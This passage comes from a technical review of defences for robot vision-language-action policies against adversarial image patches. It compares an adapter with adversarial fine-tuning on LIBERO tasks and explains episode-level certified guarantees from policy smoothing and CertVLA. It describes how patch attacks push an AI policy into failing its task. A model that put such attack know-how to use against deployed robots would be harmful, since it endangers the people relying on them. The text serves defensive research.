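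Candidate training states for the adapted policy came from one, two and five action chunks after onset, the point at which the patch begins to change the original policy's actions clearly and repeatedly. A state qualified only if the original policy completed the task from it once the patch was removed but failed if the patch stayed. About half of the states met both conditions (151 of 303 on LIBERO-Long and 198 of 348 on LIBERO-Goal). In each of these states, the adapted policy received the patched image and learned to output the action the original policy would have chosen from the clean image. Clean demonstrations in the training data helped preserve the policy's normal behavior.

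In the test, the adapted policy replaced the original policy one or five chunks (0.4 or 2 seconds) after the patch appeared. The patch stayed in view until the end. It was one of three EDPA patches that Wu and colleagues had not used in training.

The table compares the adapter's task success rate under the continuing attack with that of two simpler kinds of training. Image augmentation changes the colors and lighting of clean demonstrations. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning pastes patches into images from clean demonstrations but doesn't use any states that an attack produced.

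| Training | Long, help after 1 chunk | Long, after 5 chunks | Goal, after 1 chunk | Goal, after 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Image augmentation | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

An extra 1.6 seconds of delay lowered the adapter's success rate by 27 points on LIBERO-Long and by 49 points on LIBERO-Goal. The success rates of the adapter and ordinary fine-tuning never differed by more than six points. A third version, trained only on states from one chunk after onset, performed similarly. Delay therefore mattered far more than the choice among these methods, as long as training included adversarial patches.

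Wu and colleagues don't claim that their adapter is better than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. The samples were too small to show a modest difference, with 26 episodes on LIBERO-Long and 28 on LIBERO-Goal, each repeated with three separately trained networks. On LIBERO-Long with the shorter delay, the adapter succeeded in 37 of 78 attempts and ordinary fine-tuning in 38.

How the adapter was trained may explain why the attack-produced states didn't help more. Its training targets were the original policy's own actions, and Wu and colleagues left out every state from which that policy couldn't recover. The adapter could therefore learn to act as if the patch weren't there, which ordinary fine-tuning also teaches, but not how to recover from states where the original policy always failed. An expert would have to supply the correct actions for those states, as in DAgger. It's unclear whether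 this would help the agent recover in more episodes.

Much of the drop after five chunks is likely due to episodes that had become unrecoverable before help arrived. Wu and colleagues write that they evaluated the adapter on states from which the original policy can recover, which would rule out this explanation if it were true at both delays. It probably wasn't true at the later one, because 26 of the 30 LIBERO-Long episodes qualified, while in the main experiment only 36% of episodes were still recoverable five chunks after onset, even with the patch removed.

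The start times were also fixed in advance, with no detector to trigger the adapter. A real detector takes time to respond and may miss an attack or raise a false alarm. One could avoid this delay by using the adapted policy from the first step. Its success rate without an attack was 93.3% on LIBERO-Long, the same as the original policy's, so there may be little reason to wait for an attack. (Each trained network attempted only 30 clean episodes per group, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.)

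Permanent protection may not be enough either. An agent that used Xu and colleagues' retrained encoder from the start still failed most of the longest tasks. The results also don't cover an attacker who computes new patches against the adapted policy. The test patches were new, but they came from the same EDPA method as the training patches.

### What a guarantee for a whole episode promises

A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger attack. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a guarantee that covers every attack within a given budget. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before choosing an action, which makes it harder for a small adversarial change to have a reliable effect.

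Let p be the probability that the agent completes its task with this noise but without an attacker. Under any attack with a total size of at most B, the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 95%, the agent is guaranteed at least 74% for B = σ and 36% for B = 2σ. The attacker may watch the agent and choose each perturbation in response to what has happened so far. In practice, p has to be estimated from many runs, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per task and 95% confidence.

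The budget B covers the whole episode. It is the square root of the sum of the squared perturbation sizes, so n perturbations of equal size e use e√n. With a budget of 0.47σ, the attacker can perturb one step by 0.47σ, 22 steps by 0.1σ each, or 220 steps by about 0.03σ each. The guarantee is 88% in all three cases, and it doesn't weaken in longer episodes.

Most of the attacks described so far instead have a new budget at every step. The formula still applies, but the total grows with the number of attacked steps, as the table shows for perturbations of at most 0.1σ each and p = 95%.

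| Attacked steps | Largest possible total | Guaranteed task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10σ | 94% |
| 22 | 0.47σ | 88% |
| 220 | 1.48σ | 56% |
| 520 | 2.28σ | 26% |

Earlier certificates for such agents covered individual steps, for instance by proving that no permitted perturbation changes the action. If the proof holds at every step, the attack has no effect on the episode, but if it fails at even one, there is no useful guarantee for the total reward. Kumar and colleagues instead allow some actions to change, as long as the final result is good enough. A Pong agent can therefore make a wrong move while the ball is far away without invalidating the guarantee.

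Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four simple tasks, including CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, usually in about 100 steps. On these two, the guaranteed score was higher than what an undefended agent scored when actually attacked. The protected agents scored much higher under attack than the guarantee, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the guarantee is conservative or because their attack was too weak.

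Kumar and colleagues' guarantee doesn't account for the agent's ability to recover. Its formula is based on a worst case in which the attacker uses the entire budget on the first step and this one perturbation determines all later rewards. Such a task is possible, so the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. In a full game of Pong, a mistake in one rally has little effect on the next, but the formula doesn't take this into account, and they obtained no useful guarantee for the full game. The guarantee for the cart and pole described earlier could account for recovery because it used the equations of motion, which Kumar and colleagues' method doesn't need.

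The budget also excludes most patches. If a 50-by-50-pixel patch changes each of its 7,500 color values by half the brightness range, the size of the change is about 43 in one image and about 640 over 220 images. For a useful guarantee, σ would have to be hundreds of times the full brightness range, and the agent would see only noise.

*CertVLA* (2026) defends against patches by assuming a limit on the area an attacker can change, rather than on the size of the change. It covers parts of the image with masks and compares the resulting actions. When it certifies a decision, the action chunk is guaranteed to be close to one predicted from an image in which a mask hides the attack. Wang and colleagues object that this is slow because the policy must run several times per decision.

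*CertVLA* also aims to extend the guarantee from single decisions to the whole task, which is hard because small permitted deviations can add up. Suppose each certified chunk may differ from the clean one by up to ε, and L limits how strongly that difference affects the next state, as in Puthumanaillam and colleagues' bound. If errors shrink to 0.8 times their size from one look to the next, the robot is at most 5Lε from its clean path after 28 looks. If they grow to 1.1 times their size, the limit is 134Lε, which may be too large to guarantee that the bowl ends up on the plate.
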